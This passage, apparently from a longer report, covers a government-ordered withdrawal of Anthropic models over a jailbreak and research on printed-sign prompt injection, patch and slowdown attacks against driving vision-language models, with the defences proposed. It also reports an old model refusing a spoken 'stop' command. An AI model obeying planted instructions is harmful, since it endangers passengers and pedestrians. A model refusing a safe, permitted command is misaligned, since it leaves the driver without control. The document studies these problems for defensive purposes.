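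The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export controls are an awkward substitute for a recall. A recall applies to a defect regardless of who owns the car, whereas these controls applied to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using a model with an unfixed jailbreak. American vehicle law also lets a manufacturer present its case before NHTSA orders a recall, a process that takes longer than the 90 minutes in this case.

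Technically, the withdrawal worked far better than a vehicle recall usually can, because Anthropic could cut off every user at once. The Teslas that misread McAfee's taped sign stayed on the road with the same hardware. But the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

### Who can inspect, publish and order a recall

| | A production car | Fable and Mythos | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
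|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it | Authorities, and anyone who can buy or rent one | Officials and partners with special access; anyone else through an ordinary Fable account | Anyone with enough computing power |
| What testers can examine | The whole car, but usually not its software | Answers, and whatever else Anthropic provides | The weights themselves |
| Who can order a withdrawal | Authorities such as NHTSA | The US government, as in June 2026, and the European Commission | A government could order Moonshot to stop offering it |
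| What a withdrawal achieves | Repairs, if owners bring their cars in or install an update | Access ends almost immediately | Existing copies keep working |

The European Commission's powers come from the AI Act, not the voluntary Code. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can evaluate the most advanced models and ask their providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine providers that don't comply.

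Public accounts of official tests vary widely in detail. NIST's page on Kimi K3 describes the tests and their results. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair, but Anthropic's announcement reports only that CAISI considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Readers can't tell how long CAISI's testers spent or what they tried, and a calculation like Clymer's needs both. Some secrecy is justified because a full account of a failed attack may help the next attacker improve it, but publishing the number of hours and attempts would reveal much less.

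Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It has also promised to report significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every developer of the most advanced models.

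## Written signs that instruct a vehicle's vision-language model

Some developers now put language models in vehicles, which exposes those vehicles to both physical attacks and manipulation of the language model. In a physical form of prompt injection, an attacker can print an instruction on a sign, and a model that reads the sign may follow it.

### Models that read the road

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. A conventional sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs, so it has no label for a handwritten board with the words "Bridge out, use farm track". A vision-language model can read the board and work out what to do, and developers want to use it for rare situations like this. In DriveLM, a research system, the model receives pictures from six cameras and answers a series of questions, such as where each object is heading and which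 actions could cause a collision. It then chooses an action, such as stopping or turning left.

Waymo gives its vision-language model a narrower job, interpreting unusual scenes from camera data. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this model, which is trained using Google's Gemini, alongside a faster component that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

A genuine warning and an attacker's sign both reach the model as pixels, with nothing to show who put up the sign. Text can also outweigh the rest of the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

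### Printed commands

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested whether printed commands could take over the decisions of cars and drones. They used GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open one. Their attacker couldn't see inside the models but knew the developer's instructions to them and could try out signs beforehand.

For the driving test, the team added signs to photographs of real streets, choosing scenes where a wrong command could cause a collision. They ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered scene and took its most common answer as correct. An attack succeeded if the model gave the command the attacker wanted. The table compares how often attacks succeeded with how often the models gave the same command without a sign.

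| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, scenes used to design the signs | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Driving, new scenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone choosing a safe roof to land on | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
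| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The small robot car was in a university corridor with another robot directly in front of it, so the right command was to stop. The team printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene through the car's camera in good and poor light. In one explanation, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward. The model had recognised the danger, unlike a detector fooled by a sticker, but still gave the wrong command, so a better detector wouldn't have helped.

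GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when the team held up some plain signs telling the car to go on. Signs could also work in Chinese and Spanish, which would make the attack harder for some bystanders to recognise.

The driving results count wrong commands for individual pictures, so, like the frame-by-frame rates for stickers, they don't measure how often a car would crash. The team ran one drone test as a closed loop, in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

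Both models were also general-purpose ones, not trained specifically to drive. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, by altering the wording of its navigation commands. In three tests, this changed the model's stated reasoning in 44% to 63% of attempts, but the collision rate rose by no more than 1.4 percentage points. The altered text came through the model's text input, not from a sign. Still, the results suggest that specialised training doesn't remove the weakness and that a model's stated reasoning can change without changing how it drives.

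### Obeying some signs and ignoring others

Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of the image, checking the model's output for planted commands, or training the model to resist them. They also explain that a car can't accept instructions only from people it knows, as a household robot could, because it has to obey strangers such as a road worker holding a handwritten sign. It can't ignore all text for the same reason. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the team plans to study ways of authenticating instructions and checking whether they are compatible with the robot's task and safety.

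In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore misleading text without also ignoring legitimate text. In their main test, a model editing pictures at a user's request had to obey legitimate notices in the picture, such as a copyright warning, and ignore misleading instructions. With a filter that removed all such text, the model followed neither the misleading instructions nor the legitimate notices. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no filter, followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the legitimate notices. GPT-5 would have scored perfectly on a test that used only malicious signs, but a car that ignored "Road closed" signs as often would be dangerous.

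One proposed defence uses three model calls. The first lists the text in the picture, the second judges whether that text is a legitimate constraint, and the third plans the action. Across seven styles of planted text, the system with GPT-4o followed at most 5.3% of misleading instructions and at least 80.7% of legitimate notices. In two edited street scenes, an unprotected model turned right because of a billboard and drove on despite a "Road closed" sign. With the judging step, it made neither mistake.

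Chang and colleagues acknowledge that three calls in a row could be too slow for driving. They also didn't test text designed to fool the judging step. The simplest such text might be a false "Road closed" sign, since it would have the same wording as a real one, and many human drivers would obey it too.

### Resistance to older attacks

Vision-language models may resist attacks that contain no words better than conventional networks do. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained six vision-language models on three driving tasks and compared them with conventional networks. None of the models had encountered the attacks during training.

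| Task | Attack | Accuracy lost by conventional networks | Accuracy lost by the six vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | A shadow across the sign | 39 and 73 points | 8.6 to 15.8 points |
| Choosing a steering direction | A patch that looks like dirt on the road | 40 points | 0.3 to 14.3 points |
| Detecting cars | Camouflage on the car | about 34 points | 0.1 to 7.1 points |

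The paper's summary gives an average loss of less than 8%, but the six models lost an average of 12.7 points on signs alone, which is still much less than the conventional networks lost. Adversarial training raised a conventional sign classifier's accuracy under attack from 56% to 69%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal signs, as it usually does, from 95% to 74%.

However, earlier researchers had designed all three attacks against conventional networks. The comparison therefore shows mainly that these attacks transfer poorly to vision-language models, much as most published sign patterns failed to transfer to production cars. It doesn't measure how well the models would resist attacks designed for them.

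Some of the same researchers later tested three other vision-language driving systems in the same way. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with computed patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards. The systems recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch and 3.8% to 6.3% without one. One system mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of its descriptions without the patch and in 21% with it.

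Burbano and colleagues had much less success with a computed patch, which covered 5.5% of the picture and changed another model's choice of landing site only 10% of the time. Resistance to patches therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the attacker's effort. But the high attack success rates in simulation make it hard to call vision-language models inherently robust.

Replacing a conventional detector with a vision-language model thus seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the damage from shadows and camouflage made for conventional detectors. It also lets attackers use ordinary printed words. These attacks are somewhat less secret, because passers-by can read the words and report them.

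Running a classifier and a vision-language model side by side, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues also propose, seems better than replacing one with the other. A shadow that fools the classifier often won't fool the vision-language model, and the classifier has no label for a written command like "proceed". But both models use the same camera, and the car needs a rule for when they disagree.

### Refusals and slow answers

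Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested what happens when a driver speaks to the model directly. They used Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes speech and has a language model choose a script to control the vehicle. In a laboratory set-up, they gave each of four models 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking.

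GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models and the software's default, responded to "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three chose to stop. One refusal by an old model doesn't show how common such refusals are, and Feakins and colleagues claim only that they can happen.

Refusing is usually safe for a chatbot, but for a driving model, the safety of a refusal depends on the command and on what the car is already doing. Refusing to speed up would normally be harmless, but if the model refuses to stop, the car keeps moving.

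A carmaker can't solve this by training the model never to refuse. In the same study, the speech software once produced no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", so Claude Opus 4.5 received an empty command and chose to move to the left lane. Doing nothing, or asking the driver to repeat the command, would have been much safer.

The car could instead treat a refusal as a component failure and have another system take over if no valid command arrives in time. A few vital commands don't need to go through the model. The simple keyword rule that Feakins and colleagues used for comparison chose "stop" correctly.

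Time was a bigger problem than refusals for all four models.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 1.5 km |

A driver can wait three seconds for a lane change but not for emergency braking. Among models built for speed, MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured response times of 851 milliseconds for one vision-language model and 80 milliseconds for a newer one. The newer model's time is within the 100 milliseconds they give as a typical target, but they used a data-centre processor more powerful than most cars can carry.

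An attacker could also cause delays on purpose. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for so long that it responds late. Text on a subject the model avoids might also provoke a refusal, though Feakins and colleagues didn't test this.

### Assuring another company's model

A carmaker that trains its own detector can choose the training images, record where they came from and add more when a test reveals a gap. It can do little of this with a general-purpose model from an AI company. Feakins and colleagues, one of whom works at Jaguar Land Rover, point out that the carmaker has to show that the model is safe in a particular car, even though the AI company decided how to train it and on what data. If the model fails to stop the car, the carmaker may be unable to trace the failure to a specific part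 of the training.

The carmaker can add written instructions, such as "always obey a request to stop", but it relies on the same model to follow them. It can also train the model further on driving examples, if the AI company allows this, but Feakins and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects. The carmaker cannot test every possible command because drivers can phrase a request in any way.

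Feakins and colleagues drafted a safety case for this kind of voice control but couldn't complete it, because they had no proven way to monitor the model during driving and the measured delays contradicted the claim that it would respond in time. ISO/PAS 8800 offered limited help because it has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and intentions for the system.

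### Checks that read no text

A carmaker doesn't have to prove that the model is always right if another system can overrule it. For example, a collision check can use lidar or radar to look for solid objects in the car's planned path, and brake if it finds one. Words on a sign can't change the distances it measures. In the corridor test, a check like this would probably have stopped the robot car whatever GPT-4o commanded, because the obstacle was directly ahead.

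Several companies describe designs of this kind. Mobileye uses its vision-language model to guide planning and leaves safety-critical control to a faster system with formal safety rules. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that the model can make the car more cautious or more willing to give way, but doesn't issue steering or braking commands. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system alongside the end-to-end network that does the main driving. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk and that even the best models hallucinate. These are the companies' own accounts, not results from tests with printed commands.

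A collision check can't catch every bad instruction. If a sign sends the car into an empty street closed to traffic, there may be nothing to hit until it is too late. Comparing the turn with the planned route could catch this, much as the GPS rule defeated some steering attacks in simulation. Waiting for several frames to agree would help less, because a printed sign stays in view as the car approaches. Fernandez and colleagues' patches worked for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or about three to four seconds.

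Another option is to let the model make the car more cautious but never less. A sign with the word "proceed" then can't override a decision to brake, but an attacker could still use a sign to make the car slow down or stop for no reason.
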